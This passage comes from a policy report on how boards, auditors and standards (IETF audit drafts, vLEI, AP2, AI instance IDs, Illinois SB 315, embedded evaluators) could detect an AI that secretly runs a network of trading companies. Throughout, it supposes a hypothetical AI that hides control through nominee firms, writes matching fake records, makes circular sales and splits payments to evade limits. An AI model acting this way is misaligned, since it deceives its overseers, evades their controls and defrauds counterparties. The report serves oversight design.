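The agency in the example has another reason to stay out. If it passes the whole delegation chain to the manufacturer, the manufacturer learns that the importer is the real customer. It can then bypass the agency next time by offering the importer a lower price. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that the audit context would reveal who took part earlier in a job, how big the job was and how its parts fit together. They also warn that registering an entry in the transparency log shows that something happened at a certain time, even if the log contains only fingerprints. A competitor who knew which entries were the importer's could count its deals.

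One proposed fix is for the agency to replace the chain with a meaningless number before it contacts the manufacturer, and to keep the key to that number itself. This protects the agency's business, but it also gives the agency control over the link that an auditor needs. If the agency later refuses to help, the auditor cannot connect the job in records 6 and 7 to the importer.

Another option in the proposal is to encrypt the chain so that only a particular auditor can read it. The manufacturer would store the chain without learning whose pans it was making, and the auditor could read it later without asking the agency. This looks like the better choice for a group such as the developer's, where the company in the middle may not want to cooperate. But the companies have to agree on an auditor before the deal, which strangers may not manage, and the developer should not choose an auditor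 who is supposed to check the developer.

Chan and colleagues suggest varying how much detail an investigator gets and how many records she can open. She could begin with totals, then open individual records without names, and get the names only after showing a good reason. That would be enough in the saucepan example. It is less suitable for finding hidden links between companies, because she needs the names to find a link but cannot justify seeing them until she has found one.

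### When one AI runs all three companies

Suppose next that the developer's AI secretly runs the agency and the manufacturer as well as the importer, through companies that contractors have registered in their own names. It writes all seven records, signs them with three different keys and registers them on time. The records would agree perfectly even if the pans did not exist.

| What the auditor wants to know | All three keep records | The agency's are missing | One AI runs all three |
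|---|---|---|---|
| What the overseer asked for | Steel pans | Steel pans | Steel pans, as the overseer can confirm |
| What the agency ordered | Aluminium pans | Aluminium pans, if the manufacturer has the signed order | Whatever the AI wrote |
| Who changed the order | The agency | The importer's agent or the agency, and perhaps the manufacturer | The AI, although the records may blame any of the three |
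| Whether the manufacturer shipped anything | Its own record, which the importer had reason to dispute | The same | Only outsiders such as a carrier can show it |

The auditor can prove in court that the three signatures are genuine and can use the log to prove that nobody changed the records after registration. But the records' agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate, because one AI wrote them all. Kühlewind and Birkholz list collusion among the operators of all the roles as a problem that their design does not solve, and an AI that writes all the records does not need to collude with anyone.

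Even a little doubt about whether companies are independent makes their matching records much weaker evidence. Suppose, as before, that one sale in ten is a sham and that an independent company's records match 98% of genuine sales and 10% of shams. If the records of two independent companies match, the chance of a sham drops from 10% to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a single AI runs both companies and makes their records match for shams as readily as for genuine sales. After the same two matches, the chance of a sham is about 2.3%, some twenty times as high. If the same AI might also run any further companies, no number of matching records can push the chance below about 2.2%, and the auditor has to find out who controls the companies to lower it further.

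An outside log still limits what the AI can do. The AI has to commit to its story when the deal supposedly takes place, before it knows what the auditor will ask. If she asks in March about a delivery in December, the AI cannot produce a new delivery note without the log showing that it was registered in March. Human forgers often get caught this way because they fill in details only when someone asks. An AI can more easily write all seven records at the time, for every sham sale, in case someone looks. It would have more trouble faking the records of a freight company, customs office or warehouse that it does not run, so an auditor who doubts the seven records should ask one of those for an eighth. A sale of "advisory services" may involve no such outsider except the bank.

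The circular sales expose a different weakness. The job number follows one request from beginning to end, and the agent that starts the job chooses the number, so the AI can start each of the three sales as a separate job. Each sale then has a complete and accurate trail, with valid signatures from the buyer and the seller, but none of the trails refers to the others. An auditor who examines them one at a time will approve all three. To find the circle, she would have to combine the trails of many jobs and look for money or services that return to where they started.

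The developer's internal logs should show that its model wrote all seven records about the pans. So a developer that wants outsiders to believe its audit trail would have to let them compare the companies' records with those logs.

### Where the standard stands

None of this is a standard yet. The proposal by Kühlewind and Birkholz is an individual draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which has no official standing. It expires on 11 March 2027 unless they renew it, and the field names in its sample records are placeholders. The proposed records are meant for reconstructing events afterwards. It may be possible to use them to stop an agent while it is acting, but Kühlewind and Birkholz leave that for others to work out.

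In May, Kühlewind, Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft asked the IETF for a meeting to form a working group (Kühlewind, 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*). They expected about 100 people to attend. In their view, most of the parts already exist, including standards for passing on permissions, for remote attestation and for transparency logs, and the main new piece would be a common model for the records. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and the request's public history lists no reason.

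The subject then got a place at IETF 127, which the IETF Administration LLC (2025) had scheduled for 14 to 20 November in San Francisco. The IETF agenda gives the session 90 minutes, including 30 for open discussion of what a working group should cover. It excludes presentations of draft solutions and ends with questions to the room, but it records no answers. A show of hands would not have settled the matter. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), from a July meeting on how agents communicate, described the show of hands there as non-binding until participants confirmed the result on the mailing list.

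The United States is at a similarly early stage. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology received about 650 responses to a concept paper on agent identity in February. The institute is still looking for baseline requirements, such as how to tell agents from people and establish who delegated what. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer, told the same conference that trust will need regulation in the long term. That seems right for the agency in the example, which has good commercial reasons not to share its records. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* distinguishes standards bodies, which turn principles into technical requirements, from governments, which write and enforce obligations.

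IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a separate draft from August, addresses whether the manufacturer should accept the order at all, a question that comes before any audit. It starts from the rule that each step in a delegation chain should only narrow the authority it passes on. With present methods, often only the company that issued a permission enforces this rule. The manufacturer would have to trust that the agency's agent has no more authority than the importer gave it, even though the manufacturer has no agreement with the importer. The draft aims for a chain that the manufacturer can check for itself. The manufacturer would still need to know that the importer's agent really came from the importer. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that a World Bank specialist considers today's proof that someone may represent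 a company weak.

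## Credentials and payment mandates that tie an agent to a company

A manufacturer that receives an order from an unknown agent wants to know which company will pay and whether that company authorised the agent to place the order. A credential is a signed digital document that can answer both questions before the deal, while an audit trail mostly helps afterwards. The most developed plan for company credentials comes from the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a non-profit organisation that manages a worldwide system of company identifiers.

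### From a company's identifier to an agent's permission

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies a single legal entity. The first four characters identify the organisation that issued the code, and the last two help catch typing errors. Anyone can look up the code in a free public database to find the company's official name and registered address. Hood (2026) notes in *AGTP-LEI*, a draft standard for using LEIs with AI agents, that regulators such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission already rely on them in required reports.

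Anyone can also copy an LEI, so quoting one proves nothing. GLEIF therefore created the verifiable LEI (vLEI), a set of signed credentials that a company and its staff can present. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper, proposes extending it to agents. The chain would work as follows:

1. GLEIF authorises certain firms to issue vLEIs.
2. One of these firms gives the company a credential that contains its LEI.
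3. A role credential ties a named person, such as the finance director, to the company.
4. That person issues an "Agent Mandate Credential" to the agent.

Only the agent's credential is new. It would state the kinds of action the agent may take, any limit on amounts, the counterparties it may deal with, and how long the permission lasts. GLEIF leans towards creating the agent's identifier as a branch of the finance director's, which would tie the agent to a person from the start.

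Suppose the freight broker's finance director allows the AI to pay for transport and advice, up to $50,000 a week, until the end of March. The AI instructs the bank to pay the kitchenware importer $40,000 for "advisory services" and attaches the whole chain of credentials. The AI never needs the account's password, so it cannot leak it. The bank checks each signature back to GLEIF, confirms that nobody has cancelled any of the credentials, and compares the payment with the mandate. The payment is within the mandate, so it goes through whether or not the importer gave any advice.

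Much of this is unfinished. GLEIF has not defined the exact fields, and payment companies have no standard way to receive and check the chain. It is also undecided whether an agent may pass part of its mandate to a subagent. If a person had to issue every mandate and an AI started 500 subagents a week, each of the ten overseers would have to sign 50 mandates a week.

The finance director's signature may be the weakest part of the chain. Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells face-recognition checks, has warned that a password or passkey alone cannot show whether a person or her agent approved something, Biometric Update reports. An AI with access to the finance director's computer might therefore be able to issue its own mandate, and the bank would see a valid chain.

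### What the bank still has to find out

The mandate's terms are set in advance, but whether a payment should go through also depends on facts that change, such as how much the agent has already spent. GLEIF leaves these facts to a "policy engine", software that checks each payment against current sanctions lists, spending totals and other conditions.

A weekly limit works only if someone tracks total spending. If the broker has accounts at two banks and the AI sends $40,000 through each, each bank sees a payment below the $50,000 limit, but the AI has spent $80,000. GLEIF points out that on open payment networks no single intermediary knows the current state of an agent's authority.

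GLEIF lists five candidates for running the policy engine, without choosing between them: the customer's bank, the payment network, an identity provider, a specialised start-up, or the customer itself. The developer's own engine could check invoices and deliveries that a bank never sees. But an auditor would have to trust the developer's account of what the engine had blocked, while a bank's list of refused payments would be an independent record. The developer could run the detailed checks itself and also ask the bank to enforce a few simple limits.

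Cancelling a mandate may also not take effect immediately. GLEIF estimates that a computer can check a chain of four credentials in about a millisecond if it has recent copies of the keys and cancellations. Fetching new copies for each check could take several seconds, so banks that handle many payments will prefer saved ones. Together, the forty companies make about 60 transactions an hour, day and night. If the overseers cancelled every mandate at once and the banks updated their copies hourly, up to about 60 more transactions could go through.

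### Identifying the software

A vLEI would let the bank identify a company but not a particular AI. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session or one running agent with its own user and history. The ID would contain a code for the system and another for the instance. It would also link to the system's documentation, to a database of past incidents, and to the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

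They focus on instances because two copies of one system can behave differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one. In one of their scenarios, a user's agent creates subagents at several AI providers to make scam calls. The telephone company records each subagent's ID, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. In the forty-company group, such links could show that the broker's purchasing agent and the importer's sales agent came from the same AI, even though their vLEIs named different companies.

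The links are easy to break. A user can copy the text from one instance into a new one, which then has the same information but no recorded ancestor. People can also lend IDs or run a model on their own hardware. Chan and colleagues describe how signatures and encryption can prevent forgery, but note that a genuine ID may still contain wrong information. As of April 2024, for instance, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the model.

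They recommend only limited experiments, mainly where an AI makes large payments or contacts people. They would still let agents without an ID use a service, perhaps at a slower rate. That is reasonable for ordinary users, but it means a missing ID would not stop a hidden company from trading.

### A mandate for one purchase

Payment mandates record what a user authorised an agent to buy. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. Under AP2's current rules, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Checkout Mandate shows the seller what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the payment what the agent may spend.

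If the user is present, she approves the finished purchase herself. If she isn't, she signs an "open" mandate with her conditions, and the agent later signs a "closed" one for a specific purchase. Suppose the importer had used AP2 to buy its 2,000 steel saucepans from the sourcing agency. Its Checkout Mandate would have included these fields:

| Part | Field | Meaning | In this purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
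| Open | vct | Type and version of the mandate | mandate.checkout.open.1 |
| Open | constraints | The user's conditions | 2,000 stainless-steel saucepans |
| Open | cnf | Public key of the agent that may use the mandate | The importer's purchasing agent |
| Open | exp | Time when the mandate expires | Friday evening |
| Closed | checkout_jwt | The offer, signed by the seller | 2,000 pans at $14 each, with a description |
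| Closed | checkout_hash | Fingerprint of the offer | A short string of characters |

The Payment Mandate would contain the $30,000 budget and the same fingerprint, which ties the money to this offer. If the agency's offer described aluminium pans, its own software would have to reject the order because the offer broke the user's condition. If the agency offered steel and delivered aluminium, the importer could use the signed offer as evidence.

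These checks are less useful when one AI runs both sides. The seller is responsible for comparing the goods with the user's conditions, and a seller that the AI secretly controlled could skip that step. A bank that checks the Payment Mandate doesn't need to see the goods, so it may not notice that the step was skipped. AP2 also allows one organisation to fill several or all of the protocol's roles. An auditor would have to get the two mandates and their receipts from different parties, and AP2 does not yet have an automatic way to retrieve them.

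AP2 also fits a shopper better than a large business. Its rules let an agent present another open mandate only after a rejection, to stop it from using one approval for several purchases. If 5,000 of the group's 10,000 weekly transactions were purchases, the overseers would have to sign 5,000 sets of conditions, or 500 each. At thirty seconds per set, each overseer would spend more than four hours a week signing, with little time to think about any of them. Biometric Update reports that Ryan Galluzzo, who leads identity work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has warned about this kind of "consent exhaustion". GLEIF's mandate avoids it by covering a class of payments for a period, but then nobody approves the individual payments.

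The three schemes therefore give overseers different parts of the answer to their four questions.

| Question | Agent mandate under a vLEI | ID for an AI instance | AP2 mandates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | The company, the person who gave permission and the agent's key | The AI system and the instance, with its user only if someone adds them | The agent's key and whoever signed the conditions |
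| With what authority | Permitted actions, limits, counterparties and dates | Not answered | Conditions on the goods and the payment |
| What the agent did | Only the signed instruction it sent | Perhaps past incidents, but not its transactions | The offer it accepted, and receipts |
| For what purpose | Not answered | Perhaps a hint, if the ID includes the agent's instructions | What the user wanted, but not why the agent chose this deal |

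None of the schemes would show whether the broker's $40,000 paid for real advice. AP2 comes closest, because a person has to state what she wants before the agent buys it. But if she wrote "advisory services up to $50,000", the payment would meet her condition.

### Official plans and actual use

NIST is still deciding what guidance to give. In its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), it asked how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents. Galluzzo said that respondents disagreed about whether to adapt existing standards or design new ones, and that more of them favoured adapting. NIST has decided to look at consumers' agents as well as companies'.

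NIST has published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The Identiverse conference programme entry *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* mentions a planned project to demonstrate the methods. So far, none of this requires a company to identify its agents.

Estonia and China want to go further. Biometric Update's *Identity emerges as governance layer for agentic AI* reports that Estonia has moved to give AI agents digital identities, so that people can trace each agent's actions and link it to a human. China has announced its first national standard for connecting agents, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*, which cites the South China Morning Post. The seven-part standard includes a unified system for managing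 all agents' identities. Neither article specifies whether an identity would belong to a company, a model or a single instance. The forty companies would still look separate if each had its own identity, but an identity for the AI that controls them could reveal the connection.

Figures on use are scarce, and GLEIF's paper gives no count of vLEIs. Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* reports that the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has tried the system with commercial banks and financial technology firms in a prototype called Project Aperta. Payments by agents are further along. GLEIF reports that Visa and Mastercard have processed them in live systems since December 2025.

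GLEIF also cites counts for x402, a protocol that lets software make small payments over the web. Base, one of the blockchains that carry these payments, reported about 3.1 million payments in the 30 days to 29 May 2026, worth $1.2 million, or about $0.39 each. The protocol's own dashboard and the analysis firm Chainalysis reported 72 to 75 million payments over a comparable period, worth about $24 million. GLEIF explains that Base's figure is a narrower count of payments by agents. Neither figure shows how many payments came with a credential or a mandate, so they are evidence that agents are paying for things but not that anyone can trace those agents to a company.

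### Forty valid credentials and one controller

Suppose all forty companies have vLEIs and their banks check every chain. Each chain would be valid and lead to a different LEI. Because each agent gets its identifier from a person at its own company, one AI would also appear under at least forty identifiers.

GLEIF's design lets a counterparty trace a mandate to the company's basic entry, called level 1 data. In level 2 of the LEI system, a company reports the parent that includes it in consolidated accounts. If the broker and the importer have reported this correctly, a bank could find that both belong to the developer. But level 2 relies on consolidation, so it can miss a parent that leaves a company out of its accounts. If LEIs had existed in 1997, Chewco would not have reported Enron as its parent, because Enron had left Chewco out of its accounts.

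The marketing firm would be even harder to connect, because it belongs to a contractor and has no parent company to report. The contractor can get a vLEI for the firm, prove that he is its director and issue a mandate to the AI. As with his entry in an ownership register, every statement in the chain could be true without revealing that he takes instructions from the AI.

Limits on separate companies also do not enforce a limit on the AI as a whole. Suppose the developer's board wants the AI to pay no supplier more than $100,000 a week, and each company's mandate allows $9,000 a week per supplier. If all forty companies pay the same supplier $9,000, it receives $360,000 without any company breaching its mandate. If the companies divide their accounts evenly among eight banks, each bank sees only $45,000 of that total.

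The developer can prevent this among the companies it knows about by keeping one total for the whole group. An outsider would need payment data from all eight banks and a list of the companies under common control. LEIs would make the addition easier, because a company has the same code at every bank even if its name is spelled differently. But someone still needs the legal power to collect the data and the job of adding it up, and a credential doesn't give anyone that power or that job.

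Combining the schemes would help more than perfecting any one of them. The developer could attach an instance ID to every request that leaves its systems, linking the agent to the AI that started it. A bank that received this ID along with the marketing firm's vLEI could see that the firm's agent came from the same AI as the broker's. The AI could not remove the ID if separate software added it. But it could still avoid the check by renting another provider's model for the marketing firm, or by emailing instructions to the contractor and having him sign.

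### What linked identifiers reveal about people

The more reliably an identifier links an agent's activities, the more it can reveal about the person the agent works for. Flanagan (2026) raises this objection in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, after attending November's meetings on agent identity at the Internet Engineering Task Force. Web tracking might show that someone visited several airlines' sites, while her agent's instructions might show that she needs a flight that suits a medical condition, fits her budget and gets her to a job interview her employer doesn't know about.

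Flanagan accepts that identifying agents can help establish who is liable when something goes wrong, but she argues that the information a service needs depends on why it is asking. For example, a hotel can check that an agent has permission to book a room without learning who gave the permission. Knowing which software sent a request does little to help the hotel decide whether to accept it.

Her objection is strong for private individuals. Chan and colleagues had already warned that companies could use IDs to track people across services, much as they do with cookies, and that governments could force AI providers to reveal their users. The objection is weaker for a developer's own trading companies, whose dealings an auditor would expect to see. But the contractor who owns the marketing firm looks like a private businessman, and an identifier that exposed his link to the developer's AI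 would also expose the dealings of many honest people who run small firms with an agent's help.

The usual reply is selective disclosure, which means proving one fact without revealing the rest. GLEIF distinguishes verifying a transaction from seeing it. With suitable cryptography, an agent can prove that a payment is below its limit without revealing the limit. Under a similar rule in AP2, the agent shows each party only the conditions that party needs to check.

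Selective disclosure can also allow investigations. GLEIF describes "view keys", a planned feature of zERC20, a system for private digital payments. If the authorities made a legally binding request, zERC20's operator would give them a key to one account's full payment history without the owner's consent, while other accounts would stay private.

This works well for checking a payment or investigating a known suspect. It is weaker for finding a hidden controller because, as with staged access to audit records, an investigator has to suspect a link before she can look for it.

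One compromise would be to give an agent a different number at each bank and let a single supervisor connect the numbers. The banks could not compare their customers, but the supervisor could add up one controller's payments across all of them. Limiting the scheme to businesses above a certain size would leave out Flanagan's traveller. The supervisor's records would be a very sensitive database, which someone could steal or a government could misuse. The supervisor could connect the marketing firm to the other forty companies only if someone had reported that the same AI ran it.

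## What boards and outside auditors of AI developers would need to see

No supervisor is responsible for connecting the companies that one AI runs, so for now that job falls to the developer's board and auditors. Financial auditors examine large companies' accounts but do not normally study how an AI behaves. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require a separate yearly audit of how developers manage the risks of their most powerful models.

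### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) on 6 July, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Act puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". These are developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include every company the developer controls, so the forty companies' sales would count towards the total. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The Act also applies to developers outside Illinois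 if people in the state can use their models.

From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Every year it must hire an outside auditor to check its compliance with the section of the Act that contains this duty. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls in detail, including which senior staff are responsible for them and what power those staff have. If a developer skips the audit or breaks its own framework, the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a developer at the revenue threshold, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

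The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may require her to read them on its premises and may forbid her to copy them or take notes. The Act does not mention interviews with staff or tests of running systems, although its description of the materials is open-ended. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The developer must publish a copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, but may remove trade secrets and security details.

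It is harder to tell whether the audit would cover a developer's own trading. Under the Act, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party. A developer that runs its own companies with its own model is probably using the model internally, though its lawyers might dispute whether the freight broker, a separate legal entity, is a third party. The framework must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. The developer must also send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months.

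But all of this concerns catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The definition could cover a dishonest trading AI's conduct, since it includes theft by false pretence when a model acts without meaningful human oversight. The AI is much less likely to reach the damage threshold, because at $40,000 each, more than 25,000 fraudulent payments would have to count as one incident. Losses in share value do not count, so the definition would exclude what Enron's shareholders lost. The developer could also argue that its ten overseers provided meaningful oversight. An auditor could therefore find full compliance without examining the accounts of any of the forty companies.

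Two other duties would not help much. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, but this deadline does not make it discover the incident any sooner. From 2027 it must also file a yearly statement of its own names, offices and owners, down to 5% holdings if it is privately held. The statement does not have to list the companies that the developer owns, though it requires more than the federal government now asks of American companies. Both duties are outside the section that the yearly audit covers.

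### California's bills and the White House accord

Neither California's existing AI safety law nor New York's requires independent audits, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Two California bills introduced in 2025 address who should check developers. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, where people could also report an auditor's misconduct. The register would make it easier to find a competent auditor and to notice a bad one. Certification carries more risk, because a private body that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient. Neither proposal would by itself give auditors access to a trading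 company's financial records.

On 29 September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised to monitor what their AI systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). The accord also covers internal controls and a board committee.

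Because of the word "or", a company could keep its promise without showing any outsider its accounts. It could use an evaluator, who usually tests a model, instead of an auditor, who compares records with a standard. Testing a model also provides limited information about its later business dealings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to know whether researchers can learn much from test results about settings they didn't test. Anka Reuel of Stanford University added that results become less accurate as evaluators move from a single model to many interacting agents, which is what a group of AI-run companies would be.

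The board committee may be the most useful part of the accord for the forty-company group, because it could give an auditor or a worried engineer someone to report to other than the managers who run the AI.

### Evaluators inside the developers

Outsiders can learn little from published documents. The latest AI Agent Index, which Leon Staufer and colleagues released in early 2026, describes 30 prominent agents that customers can use, based on public information and correspondence with their developers. For 25 of them, the researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about testing by outsiders. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research point out that developers may use their most capable systems internally first, when governments and the public know even less about them. The same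 would be true of a trading AI that the developer kept for itself. Stix and colleagues recommend that developers share key facts about internal use with selected outsiders.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Within a week, Anthropic named Accenture as its first partner. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and already ran a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an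 open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. If Accenture wanted to carry out the Illinois audit, someone would have to decide whether the joint business counts as a financial interest.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced on 15 October, is stronger. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, though Anthropic can make limited redactions for things like customer data and model design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that METR is allowed to tell the public what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the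 removal. METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier see less and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of the four agreements.

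| Assessor | What it will study | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, and mostly with staff whom OpenAI has approved for interviews |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the study METR had proposed |
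| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks, with no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo's work comes closest to what overseers of a trading AI would want. It will test claims that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their controls during internal use, and that the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. An AI that hid its connection to the marketing firm would make the first claim false, and overseers would rely on detecting its reasoning to catch it.

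Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than he had said it would be. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not already approved, and that the industry has no standards for this work yet. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. The Illinois audit will check this, but not until 2028.

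Talking freely with staff is valuable because employees often know about problems that nobody has written down, as the treasurer who complained about Enron's partnerships did. Under its terms, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm a point. Employees may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI dismissed three of them in the autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. In an AI-run group, few employees would know what the companies are doing, so an auditor would need access to the agents' messages even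 more than interviews.

None of the published terms for embedded evaluators mention companies that an AI runs. A developer that started a group of such companies could therefore truthfully say it had embedded evaluators while nobody was examining the companies' trading.

### What the law expects of directors

Directors have duties whether or not a safety law applies. Anthropic and OpenAI's main company are both Delaware corporations, so the leading cases come from Delaware's courts. In 1996 the Court of Chancery considered a settlement between the healthcare company Caremark and its shareholders, who had sued the directors after illegal payments to doctors cost the company about $250 million. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system that gets important information to them. He also wrote that a claim that directors failed in this duty is possibly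 "the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

Holding directors liable for poor oversight has remained difficult. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that directors are liable only if they utterly failed to set up a reporting system, or if they had one and consciously failed to monitor it. A careless board with a mediocre system is therefore usually not liable.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder proceed with a claim that directors had failed in their oversight. Three people had died after eating ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries that contained listeria bacteria. Managers had received test results showing contamination, but the suit alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular discussion of it, and no rule that managers must report such results. Blue Bell answered that it had followed food regulations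 and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The court reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. The case later settled, so no court decided whether the directors were liable.

For a developer whose trading AI had become central to its business, the closest equivalent would be a committee that regularly discusses the AI's dealings, a rule on what staff must report to it, and minutes showing that it did its work. Following food regulations did not excuse Blue Bell's board from having its own reporting system, so passing the Illinois audit might not excuse a developer's board either. But because the law requires an honest effort rather than success, the directors could meet their duty with a system that never found the marketing firm.

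The duty also covers lawbreaking more readily than bad business. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed most of a case against directors of Citigroup, a bank that had lost billions on risky mortgages, because it would not treat their failure to foresee business losses as a failure of oversight. If the developer's AI sold kitchenware below cost for a year, as Claudius did with metal cubes on a smaller scale, shareholders would probably have no claim against the board. They might have one if the AI made circular sales and the developer reported them as revenue. Both situations start with a payment that somebody should have questioned, so the board can't reliably tell them apart in advance.

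Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. It is unclear whether an AI's report would qualify. It might count as one of the company's records, but the protection for expert advice refers to a "person". A cautious board would have an employee or an outside firm check and sign the AI's reports.

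The forty companies would also have directors. An employee who sits on a dozen of their boards and has never looked at their trading comes closer to an utter failure of oversight than the developer's directors do. While a company is solvent and wholly owned, its only shareholder is the developer, which is unlikely to sue her. If the kitchenware importer became insolvent, its creditors could sue her on its behalf.

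Illinois requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers and violations, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone accused in a report. This makes it harder for directors to stay uninformed, which they might consider safer because they cannot consciously ignore a warning that never reaches them. But the right to use this channel belongs to employees who deal with critical safety incidents, and an accountant who noticed the circular sales might not be one of them.

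ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, and the state's suit is separate from any shareholder claim. But a shareholder who sued would want to know how many of the 80 incidents the board had been told about, and when. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, argues that the nonprofit at the top of the company must answer for its handling of the attack, because the nonprofit kept full control over safety decisions.

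### What to ask for, and from whom

The following list, which no law or standard prescribes, is this report's own synthesis of the cases, experiments and proposals in the earlier sections, applied to a developer that trades through its AI.

| Information | Who holds it | Available without the AI's help? | What it leaves unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies and accounts | Company registers, banks, the developer's legal staff | Yes, for companies and accounts in the developer's name | Companies that other people hold for the AI |
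| Who or what can commit each company | Banks, registers of directors, the developer's list of signing keys | Mostly | Which agent was using a login or key |
| Authority granted and changed | The developer's permission system | Yes for limits that people set, only partly for what agents pass to subagents | Whether an agent used its authority sensibly |
| Counterparties and their owners | Bank statements, ownership registers, suppliers | Partly | Nominees, and owners who take orders from the AI |
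| Dealings between the companies | Banks for payments, the companies for contracts | Yes for payments, no for unwritten promises | Sales that pass through an unlisted company |
| Confirmed bank balances | Each bank | Yes, if the auditor writes to the bank herself | What the payments were for, and accounts at other banks |
| Running agents and their logs | The developer's computing staff | Yes, if separate software writes the logs | Agents on other people's computers, and honest-looking false reasons |
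| Total exposure across the group | The developer's finance staff, lenders | Partly, because the AI drafts many of the contracts | Guarantees and side agreements nobody has recorded |
| Incidents | Security staff, customers, affected outsiders | Partly | Whatever nobody has noticed |

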